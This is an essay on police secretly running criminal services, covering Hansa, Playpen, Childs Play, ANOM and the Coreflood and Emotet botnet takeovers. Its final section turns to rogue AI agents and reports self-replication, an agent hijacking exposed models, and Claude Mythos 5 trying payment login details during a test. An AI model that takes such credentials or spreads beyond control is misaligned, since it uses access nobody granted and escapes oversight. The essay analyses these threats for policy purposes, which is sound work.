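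The Rechtbank Noord-Holland (2022), a Dutch district court, took the usual approach to evidence from American investigators in a case about another vendor. The vendor sold ecstasy on AlphaBay and Dream Market and sent it to customers in puzzle boxes. In May 2016 an American agent took over the account of an arrested customer and continued the conversation with him. The defence argued that the Americans might have gathered evidence unlawfully and that Dutch and American investigators had cooperated outside the legal rules. The court rejected these arguments and sentenced the vendor to 85 months in prison. It relied on the principle that states with similar human rights obligations should trust each other's investigations, and noted that the United States had joined a treaty with safeguards like those in the European Convention on Human Rights.

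A foreign court that reasoned the same way would presume that the Dutch police had followed Dutch law. It would not itself examine whether article 126h covered the altered message feature or whether police should have seized more parcels. To rebut that presumption, a defendant would need concrete signs of a serious violation, and the Rotterdam judgment would be a strong argument against most such claims.

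American courts also generally admit evidence collected by foreign police, even if American officers could not have collected it in the same way. They make exceptions if the foreign police's conduct was shocking or if American agents were involved enough to make it a joint operation. A Hansa user on trial in the United States could point out that the FBI had coordinated the closure of AlphaBay with the Dutch. The prosecution would reply that Dutch officers ran Hansa on their own, under Dutch orders.

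Many foreign cases probably never reached this point, because prosecutors who had other evidence against a buyer, such as an intercepted parcel, might have had little need to mention Hansa.

### People who never come before a court

Dutch courts review an undercover operation mainly when prosecutors use its results against someone. The Hansa operation was also meant to disrupt the drug trade. Oerlemans and Van Wegberg warn that people affected by a disruption usually never see a judge, so nobody checks afterwards whether the disruption was lawful. They think disruption as a secondary aim looks acceptable at first sight but needs closer legal study.

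The problem was larger at Hansa than in an ordinary infiltration because police collected data on so many people they had no intention of prosecuting. Some of those who logged in during the last month had never bought or sold anything, yet police recorded their passwords too. Dutch law requires prosecutors to notify people against whom they have used a special investigative power once the investigation allows it, unless they cannot reasonably reach them. Most Hansa users had given only a made-up name, so the seizure notice on the site may be the only notification they received.

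## Whether police should have let the trade continue

The Rotterdam court's ruling on whether the takeover was lawful did not settle whether police should have let the trade continue. Police could have closed Hansa on 20 June 2017, the day its administrators were arrested. They kept it open for another month, during which buyers placed about 27,000 orders by WIRED's count, mostly for drugs.

### The police defence

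When WIRED asked about these sales, Ras answered without hesitation, "They would have taken place anyway, but on a different market." The magazine described him and Boekelo as "surprisingly unconflicted". *Inside the Investigation That Took Down AlphaBay and Hansa*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, gives the same impression of the investigators Greenberg interviewed for his book.

Defenders of the operation can build on Ras's brief answer. On 20 June AlphaBay was still open and had about ten times as many drug listings as Hansa. A buyer who found Hansa closed could have ordered the same drug on AlphaBay, so an immediate closure would have stopped few sales. By waiting a month, police obtained thousands of addresses, located dozens of dealers and had a chance to stop parcels in the post. If the arrests and the loss of trust later prevented more sales than police had allowed, the operation reduced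 the drug trade overall.

The argument that buyers would have bought drugs elsewhere anyway is much stronger for the first two weeks of the takeover than for the rest of the month. AlphaBay went offline on 5 July. If police had then closed Hansa as well, some buyers would have gone to Dream Market and others to a local dealer, but some would have bought nothing. This last group's orders happened only because police kept Hansa open.

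Researchers disagree about how quickly trade moved elsewhere. *Drug Cryptomarkets in the 2020s* (Horton-Eddison, Shortis and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that total trade recovered within a month of AlphaBay's closure and within weeks of Hansa's. *Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?* (Stanley, 2026) cites Chainalysis data in which payments fell by about 60 percent after the closures and took roughly six months to recover. AlphaBay alone had held about 60 percent of all listings, so a fall that large suggests little of its trade moved elsewhere at first.

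The 60 percent is still a poor estimate of the additional share. It covers only the bitcoin payments that Chainalysis could identify, not purchases from local dealers. Some buyers had also just learned that Hansa was a trap and may have been afraid to order anywhere, while an ordinary closure in June would have frightened them less.

Police may also have created sales by settling disputes faster, admitting new vendors and offering a discount. According to the order counts, sales rose modestly at most under their management. But that compares police with the old administrators, who were in jail and could no longer run the market. The moral question is how many sales would have happened anyway if Hansa had been closed.

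### How the balance depends on additional sales

Nobody has measured what share of the 27,000 orders was additional. The table shows, for three assumed shares, how many sales police would have had to prevent to offset the additional orders. It assumes that the operation led to the arrests of all of the dozen top vendors arrested by March 2018.

| Share of orders that were additional | Additional orders | Sales that each of 12 arrests had to prevent |
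|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 | About 113 |
| 20% | 5,400 | 450 |
| 60% | 16,200 | 1,350 |

If Ras is right and the share was small, the police seem to need very little success to prevent more sales than they added. But customers can also buy from someone else when a vendor is arrested. If 95 percent of Hansa's orders would have gone to another market, perhaps 95 percent of an arrested vendor's sales go to another vendor. His arrest then prevents only 5 percent of the sales he would have made, so he would have had to make about 2,250 more sales for his arrest to prevent 113.

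The other two rows also give 2,250, which is 27,000 divided by 12. If buyers replace vendors as easily as they replace markets, Ras's argument implies that the sales police allowed did less harm and the arrests did less good to the same degree, so it can't settle the question for either side.

A big vendor could well have made another 2,250 sales. The man convicted in Rotterdam had, with others, delivered more than 22,000 orders. But the police can't count the full benefit of arrests they could have made without running the site. The calculation also leaves out any sales prevented by intercepted parcels or by distrust, and it treats a gram of cannabis and a gram of heroin as equally harmful.

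### The state as a participant in drug sales

Some people object to the operation regardless of its results, because they believe the state should not help anyone sell drugs. One reader of KrebsOnSecurity compared it to police selling drugs on the street for a month and then arresting all the buyers. Another replied that Hansa was a marketplace like eBay, so the police had sold nothing themselves. The Dutch authorities also distinguished between running the marketplace and selling drugs.

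That distinction is a weak defence, because German prosecutors accused the original administrators of abetting drug sales by doing the same job. A better one is that the officers, unlike the administrators, were gathering evidence under a prosecutor's order, and undercover work often requires officers to take some part in crime. The security journalist Brian Krebs told his readers that most criminal investigations that put offenders in jail involve informants or officers posing as members of the group.

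Reason pointed out that American police often let dealers keep selling until they have sold enough for a mandatory minimum sentence. It also compared Hansa to Fast and Furious, an operation in which a US agency let gun dealers sell firearms to people buying them for others. That precedent hardly supports the police, since the agency lost track of many of the guns and some turned up at crime scenes. Police likewise had no control over most of the drugs ordered on Hansa once vendors had posted them.

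DutchNews' *Undercover police officer paid €180k to store cocaine in "sting"* (2024) describes a later Dutch case in which an undercover officer had permission to pay a company to store 100 kilos of cocaine from a shipment seized elsewhere. Although the authorities already had the drugs, a defence lawyer called the move "incomprehensible", and the article compared it to the IRT scandal. The complicity objection is stronger at Hansa, where the drugs belonged to the dealers and went to real customers.

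### Overdoses among customers

Nobody has published a count of overdoses among people who bought drugs on Hansa that month. Most orders probably carried a fairly low risk of death. Horton-Eddison and colleagues report that cannabis is by far the most traded drug on darknet markets, and that heroin makes up 6 percent of their trade, compared with 28 percent of the whole European drug market. But if heroin also made up 6 percent of Hansa's physical orders, police oversaw about a thousand heroin orders. They also allowed fentanyl sales for most of the month.

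Defenders can reply that these customers would have bought opioids somewhere else, perhaps from a dealer whose product was more dangerous. Some evidence suggests that cutting off a supply can kill people. Medicine@Brown describes a study that found more fatal overdoses near the site of a police drug seizure in the following three weeks. The researchers suggested that users took greater risks when looking for a new supply. But the study concerned street markets, where a buyer may need another dose within hours, too soon for delivery by post.

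Stanley looked for a similar effect after AlphaBay and Hansa closed, using US overdose deaths from 2015 to 2019. An interrupted time series model compared the trend before July 2017 with the trend after it. The twelve-month total of deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by 677 a month before that date and by 290 a month afterwards. Stanley does not credit the closures with this slowdown, because the model showed similar changes at several other dates. Only 6 of the 30 states tested had their sharpest slowdown in July 2017.

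The study can't rule out a small or brief rise in deaths, because it used twelve-month totals, which smooth out short changes, and because few American drug users buy on darknet markets. Its published coefficients also imply that synthetic opioid deaths in July 2017 were about 2,800 above the earlier trend, an excess that Stanley attributes to the wider epidemic.

Even if closing a market causes overdoses, that would only partly justify the police's decision to keep Hansa running, because they closed it a month later anyway. The risk of overdoses would be a better argument for leaving the market open or closing it gradually.

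### Deceiving people who bought for themselves

The roughly 500 Dutch buyers police identified included people buying for their own use, according to Security Management. Critics can argue that a month of state deception is out of proportion to such a minor offence.

The best defense of deceiving small customers is that police were targeting the market and its vendors, and could not run a convincing site without doing so. The consequences in the Netherlands were also mild, since most of the buyers police contacted got only a visit.

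But police also targeted small buyers. Wilbert Paulissen, the head of detectives, told reporters that police wanted to make clear that "you should not buy drugs on the internet", according to NL Times. And the Dutch could not promise mild treatment to the foreign buyers whose addresses they sent to Europol, since some countries punish possession much more severely. They could have reduced the risk of harsh punishment by passing on only the addresses of people who had bought large amounts or especially dangerous drugs.

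### Passwords of people who never traded

Police recorded the passwords even of people who had only browsed. They could argue that opening an account on a drug market is itself suspicious, and that they could not know in advance which visitors would buy something.

That may justify recording the passwords, but not keeping them all. Hansa's database showed which accounts had bought or sold, so police could have deleted the other passwords when the operation ended. NL Times reports that prosecutor Martijn Egberts instead said the intercepted passwords would be saved. He did not disclose how the authorities would use the information, saying "we will keep [that] to ourselves for now". A stored password is a risk to its owner even if police never use it, because someone could steal it and try it on the owner's email account.

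*Applying Harm Reduction Principles to Policing of Retail Drug Markets* (2023) proposes judging drug policing by its effect on total harm, including infringements of liberty and privacy. By that standard, the police did harm by collecting the passwords of people who never traded, even if nobody misused them.

### The case for markets with ratings

Many drug policy researchers think that closing darknet markets can make drug use more dangerous. In 2015, the Global Drug Policy Observatory's *The Rise and Challenge of Dark Net Drug Markets* argued that these markets protect buyers and vendors from violence and coercion. Horton-Eddison and colleagues, writing for the same research group, add that ratings and escrow reward vendors who sell what they advertise. Accurate descriptions matter because many overdoses happen when users misjudge a drug's contents or strength.

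The markets also give health workers a way to reach drug users. Fernando Caudevilla, a Spanish doctor who co-wrote the paper, answered medical questions on Silk Road's forum under the name Doctor X. He now works with Energy Control, a service that has tested more than 5,000 samples bought on darknet markets since 2014. When it found heroin containing fentanyl, it told the markets' administrators, who removed the listings and banned the vendors. Caudevilla knows these benefits directly from his work, which also gives him a stake in the argument.

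*Will growth in cryptomarket drug buying increase the harms of illicit drugs?* (Aldridge, Stevens and Barratt, 2018) uses a formula by the drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter. It calculates total harm by multiplying the number of users by the amount each one uses and by the average harm per dose. If a market with good ratings made each dose 20 percent less harmful, but easy ordering raised total consumption by 25 percent, total harm would stay the same, since 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. Whether these markets reduce harm therefore depends on how much extra drug use they cause.

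The same researchers replied to critics in *Harms, benefits and the policing of cryptomarkets*. They accepted that darknet markets serve a particular group of drug users and may reproduce existing inequalities, but still thought it "may be short-sighted" for the authorities to ignore the benefits.

There is less evidence that closures push buyers into violent street markets. Stanley cites a 2022 study by Zambiasi that found a rise in marijuana-related street crime for 18 days after darknet markets closed, but no effect on violent crime. Horton-Eddison and colleagues are more worried about a gradual move to messaging apps, which lack independent ratings for buyers and an administrator whom health workers can warn.

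These are stronger arguments against closing Hansa than against running it, because buyers could still read reviews and complain about a bad product while police were in charge. On this view, the greater danger was the operation's aim of destroying trust in every market, since buyers who distrust them all may turn to sellers nobody has rated. Horton-Eddison and colleagues recommend that police pursue only the vendors and markets that sell the most harmful substances. Morgenthaler and Childs, commenting on the later closure of Archetyp, also question whether police are focusing on the most harmful activity online.

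### Conditions that both sides might accept

People who disagree about drug policy could still agree on limits for police who run a market. Hansa met some of them in part.

| Condition | What happened at Hansa |
|---|---|
| A short limit, fixed in advance | Partly met. Police stopped after 27 days, but Egberts said only that "we decided it was enough", which does not suggest a fixed deadline. |
| A ban on the most dangerous goods | Partly met. The fentanyl ban came late, and heroin stayed on sale. |
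| Interception where possible | Partly met. Police said that delivery companies had helped them intercept parcels, but gave no number. |
| Outside review | Mostly unmet. A prosecutor gave the order, and a court examined parts of the operation two years later. |
| Deletion of unneeded data | Apparently unmet. Authorities said they would keep the passwords, and researchers were still able to study them years later. |

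A fixed time limit would have forced police to justify each extension. They had a good reason to reconsider the operation on 5 July, when AlphaBay closed, because it became harder to argue that Hansa's sales would have happened elsewhere anyway. But the operation also became most valuable to police at that point.

Outside reviewers could have weighed those interests at the time. They could have asked for an estimate of the additional sales, and for a record of parcels stopped and any known overdoses. They would also have been a check on the police's incentive to value disruption for its own sake. According to Oerlemans and Van Wegberg, the Dutch justice ministry planned to include such alternative interventions among its measures of police performance against digital crime in 2020.

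Deleting data would have been harder to fit with the plan, because police wanted users to stay afraid. "We have the data," Ras told WIRED. "It's here, and it's not going away." Police could have kept the records of large vendors and still deleted the passwords of people who had never bought anything, but telling those people about the deletion would have weakened the threat.

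## Other criminal services that police secretly ran

Before the Dutch took over Hansa in June 2017, the FBI had run a child abuse forum for two weeks. Australian police were running another at the time of the takeover. In 2018 an informant working with the FBI began supplying criminals with encrypted phones whose messages police could read. Investigators have also taken over systems that communicate with infected computers rather than human users. In operations against two malicious programs, Coreflood and Emotet, they took control of the command servers that criminals used to send instructions to those computers.

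### Playpen

Playpen was a Tor forum where members exchanged images of child sexual abuse. The FBI seized the forum's server and then ran the site from FBI machines in Newington, Virginia. It ran the site from 20 February to 4 March 2015, according to a court complaint quoted in *Large-Scale FBI Hacking* (Schneier, 2016).

Tor hid the visitors' IP addresses from the FBI, as it later hid those of Hansa's vendors from the Dutch. To identify the visitors, the FBI used a hacking tool it called a network investigative technique. According to the digital rights group EFF, the tool probably exploited a flaw in the Firefox code inside the Tor Browser. It ran on the visitor's own computer, copied identifying details and sent them to the FBI over a connection outside Tor, so the FBI could see the visitor's real IP address.

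The FBI collected about 1,300 IP addresses from Playpen visitors this way. Hansa's Excel file revealed only 64, partly because the Dutch police targeted only vendors with it. The file also worked only if a vendor opened it outside Tor, while the FBI's method worked on any Playpen visitor with a vulnerable browser.

Police made about 870 arrests worldwide during an investigation that lasted more than two years, according to DW's *Hundreds arrested in global pedophile crackdown*, and a court sentenced the site's founder, Steven Chase, to 30 years in prison. Newsweek Pakistan reported that dozens of those arrested had abused children or produced images, and that police had identified or rescued almost 300 children.

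During those 13 days, members could still exchange images. The Dutch justification, that buyers would have found the same drugs elsewhere, is harder to apply here because an image, unlike a gram of cocaine, can be copied indefinitely, and every new viewer adds to the harm to the child in it. The John T. Floyd Law Firm, which criticised the operation from the defence side, wrote that nobody could measure the damage to victims and that agents had in effect become co-conspirators.

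Robert Bryan, the judge in one of the Playpen cases, was not much troubled that the FBI ran the site, according to the blog emptywheel. Its author asked why the FBI had to run the site when it could have installed its tool while a web host in Lenoir, North Carolina, still held the server. The FBI would then not have acted as the operator, but the images would still have circulated.

Critics also objected to the warrant. Steffensen (2016), in *The FBI Operated a Child Porn Website for Nearly Two Weeks*, notes that a single warrant from the Eastern District of Virginia authorised all the searches. Schneier found it hard to believe that one warrant could lawfully allow police to hack 1,300 computers. The FBI could not know where a computer was before hacking it, and the Dutch had the same problem with the Excel file.

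### Childs Play

Australian police ran Childs Play, another child abuse forum, for about eleven months, some twelve times as long as the Dutch ran Hansa. Police identified the site's Canadian administrator, who called himself WarHead, from a post on a technical forum asking for help with code for a second abuse site. American police arrested him and a fellow administrator in Virginia, where they had gone to abuse a child. According to DW, the two men gave police access to Childs Play, and Taskforce Argos, a unit of the Queensland police, ran the site from October 2016.

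Two officers, Jon Rouse and Paul Griffiths, posed as the founders, according to IBTimes UK's *Operation Artemis*. They talked to members and shared material. By contrast, the officers who posed as Hansa's administrators never had to supply drugs to stay convincing.

Childs Play had been on a server in Europe. The Norwegian newspaper VG, quoted in Techdirt's *Australian Police Ran A Dark Web Child Porn Site For Eleven Months* (2017), reported that police in the server's country and in Australia both saw advantages in letting the Australians run the site, because Australian law gave them unusually broad powers to monitor suspicious activity online. The Dutch also moved Hansa to their own country, but they had led that investigation from the start, whereas police chose Australia for Childs Play partly because of its law.

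By VG's count, the number of images on the site quadrupled during the eleven months. By comparison, orders on Hansa rose by at most about a third. The forum might have grown as fast under its founders, so the increase does not prove that police management attracted members. But police could have closed the site at any time, and the longer they waited, the more images members could copy.

IBTimes UK reported 1,000 arrests and more than a million user profiles. The number of profiles probably overstates the number of people involved, as Hansa's 420,000 accounts did. The arrest figure is also hard to check. According to Queensland Government (2018), Argos arrested 200 offenders and helped remove 83 children from harm in a year, but these totals cover all of the unit's work. If 1,000 is right, forces in other countries probably made most of the arrests.

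VG discovered the operation while police were still running the site. The reporters' account of their methods, *Metoderapport Childs Play* (SKUP, 2018), describes how they located the server and presents this as a world first. Police then gave them details on condition that they wait to publish until the police were ready. If a member of the forum had found the server first, the operation would probably have ended that day. It is unclear whether any court has examined what the Australian officers did on the site.

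### ANOM, a phone service built for the FBI

ANOM differed from the other services because police had it built. The FBI had been investigating Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and recruited someone who was developing the next generation of such phones by offering money and the prospect of a lighter sentence. This account comes from a convicted drug dealer's complaint, which drew on FBI memoranda and which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court summarised in its decision *2 BvR 625/25* (2025).

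ANOM phones could only exchange texts, voice messages, photos and videos with other ANOM phones. They could not make calls or open websites. The informant's existing distributors sold the phones to people they trusted, first in Australia and from the summer of 2019 worldwide. In Europe, six months of use cost €1,000 to €1,500, payable in cryptocurrency.

When Bob sends Carol a message, the ANOM app encrypts it for her. *AN0M in the High Court* (Balani, 2026) explains that the app also creates a second message containing a copy of the first and some additional data. The second message goes to a server where police can obtain it, and the FBI has the key. Carol receives the original as usual. The altered encryption feature on Hansa worked on much the same principle, but Hansa had once offered a genuine version, which ANOM never did.

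Distributors sold 921 phones in Australia between October 2018 and June 2021. In total, they sold more than 12,000 in 100 countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, and the FBI catalogued more than 27 million messages. On 7 June 2021, more than 10,000 officers around the world made over 500 arrests and searched over 700 places.

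By February 2025 police had made about 1,200 arrests, roughly one for every ten phones, and seized more than 12 tons of cocaine, 300 firearms and $58 million in various currencies. The Justice Department says the investigation prevented over 150 threats to life.

Nobody has calculated how much crime ANOM made easier, but four distributors admitted selling phones that they knew buyers would use to traffic at least 50 kilograms of cocaine. The FBI could argue that these customers would otherwise have bought phones from EncroChat or Sky ECC, two competing services. That argument became weaker after police broke up EncroChat in 2020 and Sky ECC in 2021, as Ras's defence of Hansa did after AlphaBay closed. The closures also helped to advertise ANOM, whether or not police planned this. One distributor promoted ANOM phones by contrasting them with both competitors.

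### Court rulings on ANOM in 2025 and 2026

A US federal court in San Diego refused to exclude the ANOM messages, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, did not apply to the defendants. The FBI had also largely avoided domestic privacy law by not collecting messages sent or received in the United States. All eight distributors extradited by February 2025 pleaded guilty.

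Australian police had obtained surveillance, computer access and search warrants, but no interception warrants. Two defendants facing firearms charges argued that copying their messages was therefore illegal interception. The trial judge and a state appeal court disagreed, and the defendants took the case to the High Court. While it was pending, Parliament passed a law in 2024 that treats the messages for all purposes as never having been intercepted.

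On 8 October 2025, the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld that law in *CD v The Commonwealth of Australia*. The judges reasoned that Parliament may regulate which evidence courts admit as long as courts still decide whether a defendant is guilty. They did not have to decide whether the copying had been lawful before the new law, and the appeal on that question ended.

In Germany, the dispute was about a court order that nobody there had seen. From October 2019, an EU member state had hosted the ANOM server and sent its contents to the FBI several times a week. At that state's request, the FBI refused to name it. On 23 September 2025, the constitutional court found no objection to a conviction based almost entirely on ANOM messages. It held that German courts could trust another EU state to respect basic rights unless facts emerged that undermined that trust. It added that the defendant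 could have disputed the authenticity of his messages but had not.

A week later, the press published facts of that kind. LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025) relayed a Lithuanian news site's report that the server was in the city of Šiauliai. A Lithuanian court had approved the copying in 2019, although officials had suggested that the American request should not reveal that the FBI operated the server.

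If the report is right, the judge may have thought that criminals ran the server. A request to copy a criminal gang's server is fairly ordinary, but a judge who knew that the FBI ran the service might have asked why the FBI needed a Lithuanian order. Althaus and Samek (2025), in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat*, argue that the German courts let trust in an unknown state replace real judicial review.

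Defence lawyers raised the alleged deception before Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof. In *2 StR 43/25* (2026), decided on 11 February, the judges nevertheless overturned partial acquittals by a court in Fulda, which had refused to use ANOM messages because it could not check how the authorities had obtained them. The judges said they could not investigate the new claims on appeal and left them to the court that would retry the case.

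Two Estonian applicants have brought a case about ANOM to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Gert Raal & Margus Reudolph v. Estonia* (2026), a submission in that case, the European Criminal Bar Association and Fair Trials object that defendants receive a selection of decrypted messages without the original data. To see more, defendants must show signs of error or manipulation, which they cannot find without that data. The submission also cites the concerns of Switzerland's federal court about suspecting all 11,800 users merely because they had bought a well-encrypted phone.

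Some courts have begun to demand the original data in similar cases. In January 2026 a Spanish court held that fairness required giving the defence access to the raw data from Sky ECC, and an Italian judge excluded messages from EncroChat. These rulings do not bind courts hearing ANOM cases, because French investigators had accessed both services without running them, but the evidence reached trial in much the same form.

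Dutch police, by contrast, ran Hansa under their own prosecutor's order, and a Dutch court could examine at least part of what they had done.

### Coreflood and the stop command

Coreflood was a botnet, a group of infected computers that criminals control together. Its malware recorded what people typed on those computers, including their bank passwords. By 2008 it had infected some 378,000 machines, according to Krebs (2011). The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* gives a total of more than 2 million, which probably includes machines that owners had already cleaned.

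Each machine regularly sent a short signal, or beacon, to a command server and carried out the instruction that came back. The program found the server by its domain name, as a web browser finds a site. On 12 April 2011 American authorities took over the botnet in these steps:

1. They seized five command servers and the domain names that Coreflood used. Krebs gives the number of names as 29.
2. They set up substitute servers to answer the beacons in place of the seized ones.
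3. When a beacon came from an American address, the substitute server replied with a command that made Coreflood stop running.
4. Coreflood started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, so it sent another beacon and received the command again.

This worked because Coreflood did not check who had sent a command. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets do. Their operators can sign each command with a private key, and the malware ignores commands without a valid signature. Police who control only the domain names of such a botnet can receive its beacons but cannot send commands that the malware will accept.

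The court let the government send the stop command only to machines in the United States and limited what it could record. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011), the government said it would store only each beacon's source address, port, and arrival time. One computer can send several beacons a day, and officials had no other data to tell computers apart, so they never learned how many were infected.

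They could still measure the trend. US prosecutors reported in the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that the number of daily beacons fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad between 13 and 22 April.

Foreign machines had received no stop command, and the FBI's warnings had probably reached few of their owners, so most of the decline must have had another cause. The government suggested that antivirus companies had caught up. Coreflood's operators had evaded detection by updating the program often, but once they lost their servers they could no longer update it anywhere. In the meantime, the stop command prevented theft. One hospital network had about 2,000 infected computers out of 14,000, and its staff could repair them without data leaking.

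To remove Coreflood permanently, the FBI asked identifiable victims for written consent and planned to send an uninstall command only to those who agreed. The identifiable victims included banks, airports, about thirty colleges and a police department. To reach most other owners, the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected computers and asked the providers to pass on a warning.

### Emotet and the replaced update

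Emotet spread through email attachments and links, and its operators used it to install other criminals' malware. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including over 45,000 in the United States. In January 2021, police from several countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, took control of its command servers.

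They went further than the Americans had with Coreflood and replaced the malware itself:

1. Infected machines already fetched updates from the command servers. Police put their own file on the servers in place of the malware.
2. At the next scheduled update, each machine downloaded and ran the police file.
3. The file cut the connection to Emotet's operators. From then on, as BornCity's *Emotet Malware has been automatically uninstalled on April 25, 2021* explains, the machine could reach only command servers that police controlled.
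4. The file also checked the computer's clock. At 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, it uninstalled Emotet.

Once a machine had downloaded the file, it needed no further commands, so the removal would work even if the police servers went offline. SearchSecurity names the German federal police as the force in charge of this step, while SecurityWeek writes that the Dutch police distributed the update. The two forces worked together, so both may have been involved.

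The uninstall command stopped Emotet and prevented it from starting again, but left other files behind. It also did not remove malware that criminals had already installed through Emotet, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The three months before the uninstall date gave owners time to find such programs, because a machine was easier to recognise as compromised while it still contained Emotet.

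SecurityWeek put the botnet at about a million machines. The Justice Department's higher figure covers nine months, during which some owners must have cleaned their computers. Neither figure measures how many removals succeeded. A machine that stayed off from January to April would have missed the update.

Ukrainian police arrested two people, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. The update protected computers only from the existing botnet, so any operators who remained free could try to infect new machines. The FBI and its partners later used a similar method against Qakbot, sending infected computers an uninstaller, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

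### Human users and infected machines

Coreflood accepted any correctly worded command sent from the right domain name, so nobody had to impersonate its operators as Dutch officers had impersonated Hansa's administrators. A person may become suspicious for a reason no one foresaw, such as an odd greeting or a strange working hour, but malware checks only what its programmer specified. If those checks include a digital signature, even a well-imitated command will fail without the key.

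Police also needed secrecy for much less time with Emotet than at Hansa, where an early announcement would have driven away the market's users. They announced the Emotet operation on 27 January 2021, three months before the uninstall date, and infected machines could keep fetching the police file afterward. Police had to cut off the botnet's operators before the announcement because the operators could have reacted to it.

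Hansa's active users were suspects, so police rewrote the market's software to record as much as possible. The owners of machines infected with Coreflood were victims, and the Americans promised a court that they would record almost nothing. The main danger with Hansa was harm from trade that police allowed to continue, whereas with the botnets a faulty command might disable a computer in a hospital. To address that risk, the Americans asked for consent before removing Coreflood in 2011. Ten years later, police changed software on Emotet victims' computers without asking each owner first.

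A command takes effect immediately on every machine that accepts it, whereas police in other countries had to follow up Hansa's foreign addresses one by one.

### How the six operations compare

| Service | Taken over or built | Police control | What police did | Reported result | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansa | Taken over | 27 days in 2017 | Recorded data, altered the site and sent a beacon file | About a dozen top vendors arrested by March 2018 | Police announcement, planned as part of the operation |
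| Playpen | Taken over | 13 days in 2015 | Sent malware to visitors | About 870 arrests | Court cases and press reports |
| Childs Play | Taken over | About 11 months, 2016 to 2017 | Posed as the founders and watched members | 1,000 arrests, by one report | A newspaper that had found the server |
| ANOM | Built for the FBI | About 32 months, 2018 to 2021 | Copied messages | About 1,200 arrests | Police announcement after worldwide raids |
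| Coreflood | Taken over | About six weeks planned, 2011 | Sent stop commands | Beacons down nearly 90% in the US | Court filing and announcement at the start |
| Emotet | Taken over | About three months in 2021 | Replaced the malware | Up to about a million machines cleaned | Announcement during the operation |

Among the four services with human users, longer police control did not reliably lead to more arrests. The FBI ran Playpen for half as long as the Dutch police ran Hansa, but the Playpen investigation led to many times more arrests. Police ran Childs Play for about 25 times as long as Playpen, and the reported number of arrests was similar.

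How police identified users seems to have mattered more. The FBI's tool could expose any Playpen visitor with a vulnerable browser, and ANOM gave police months of conversations in which users discussed their plans and sent photos, whereas careful vendors on Hansa could avoid several of the traps. But the crimes also differed. Police forces in many countries will investigate a suspected child abuser based on a single address, but few would do the same for someone who bought some ecstasy. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the crime.

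The arrest totals are also hard to compare because they cover different periods and places. The Hansa figure covers mainly Dutch arrests up to eight months after the market closed, while the ANOM figure includes arrests in many countries over almost four years after the raids.

ANOM is the only one of these services that was built from scratch, so it is weak evidence on whether building a service works better than taking one over. The FBI could design the surveillance into the phones and did not have to replace anyone users already knew. But attracting customers took much longer. The police also could not argue, as Ras did about Hansa, that they had merely kept an existing service open. The international arrangement that gave the FBI its copies of the messages is now the main target of the legal challenges.

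The effect of disclosure is equally uncertain. The Dutch planned to spread distrust by revealing the Hansa operation, but the results were mixed. Police revealed ANOM with a show of force that could also have spread distrust among buyers of encrypted phones. But they had already broken up EncroChat and Sky ECC, so any loss of trust may have had several causes. Spreading distrust would not have worked against Coreflood and Emotet, because their victims had never chosen to use them.

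Sending commands to the botnets stopped the malware on infected machines, which passive recording could not have done. A list of infected addresses would only have let police warn the owners. Even so, the steep fall in Coreflood's foreign beacons suggests that much of the benefit came from taking the servers away from the criminals.

The list of known cases is also probably incomplete. The Next Web's *The FBI likely ran nearly half the child porn sites* reports that unsealed court documents suggest FBI servers hosted other abuse sites besides Playpen. Police also have little reason to publicise a takeover that fails, for example because users notice it after two days and leave the site. If such failures exist, the operations in the table make the method look more reliable than it is.

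## Whether the method could work on services that AI agents use

Dutch officers had to deceive people on Hansa, while the police who took over Emotet's servers only had to put a file where infected machines would fetch it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts and online services, fall somewhere in between. They are software, like Emotet, but they can also read a notice, compare two services and react to a change their developers never planned for.

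A covert takeover would be most useful against agents running outside anyone's control, which no person or company can switch off. Such agents would still depend on services that other people run. Police could secretly take over one of these services to find out where the agents were. (Building a decoy service from scratch would be a different method, closer to ANOM than to Hansa.)

No such operation is on public record as of December 2026, although police would keep one secret while it was under way. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, describes a recent open takedown of an AI service. Microsoft got a US court's permission to take EvilTokens offline, and British police arrested two alleged operators. Criminals had paid $500 a month for the tool, which helped them break into accounts and commit fraud. EvilTokens had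 human customers and human operators, so police could treat it like any other criminal business.

### What uncontrolled agents would depend on

An AI agent can't spread without computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run.

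An agent without its own copy of the weights needs access to a model that someone else runs. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searched for exposed language models to hijack. It was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

Agents may also need money. In a 2026 security test that went wrong, Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, needed a phone number to open an email account. To buy one, it tried login details for payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. Neither attempt worked, and it turned to a free email provider instead, so a payment company would have seen only part of what it did.

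AI agents working together need somewhere to exchange messages, and they may need people for some jobs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists cloud computing, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork among the services a rogue AI might use.

### What agents did on other people's systems in 2026

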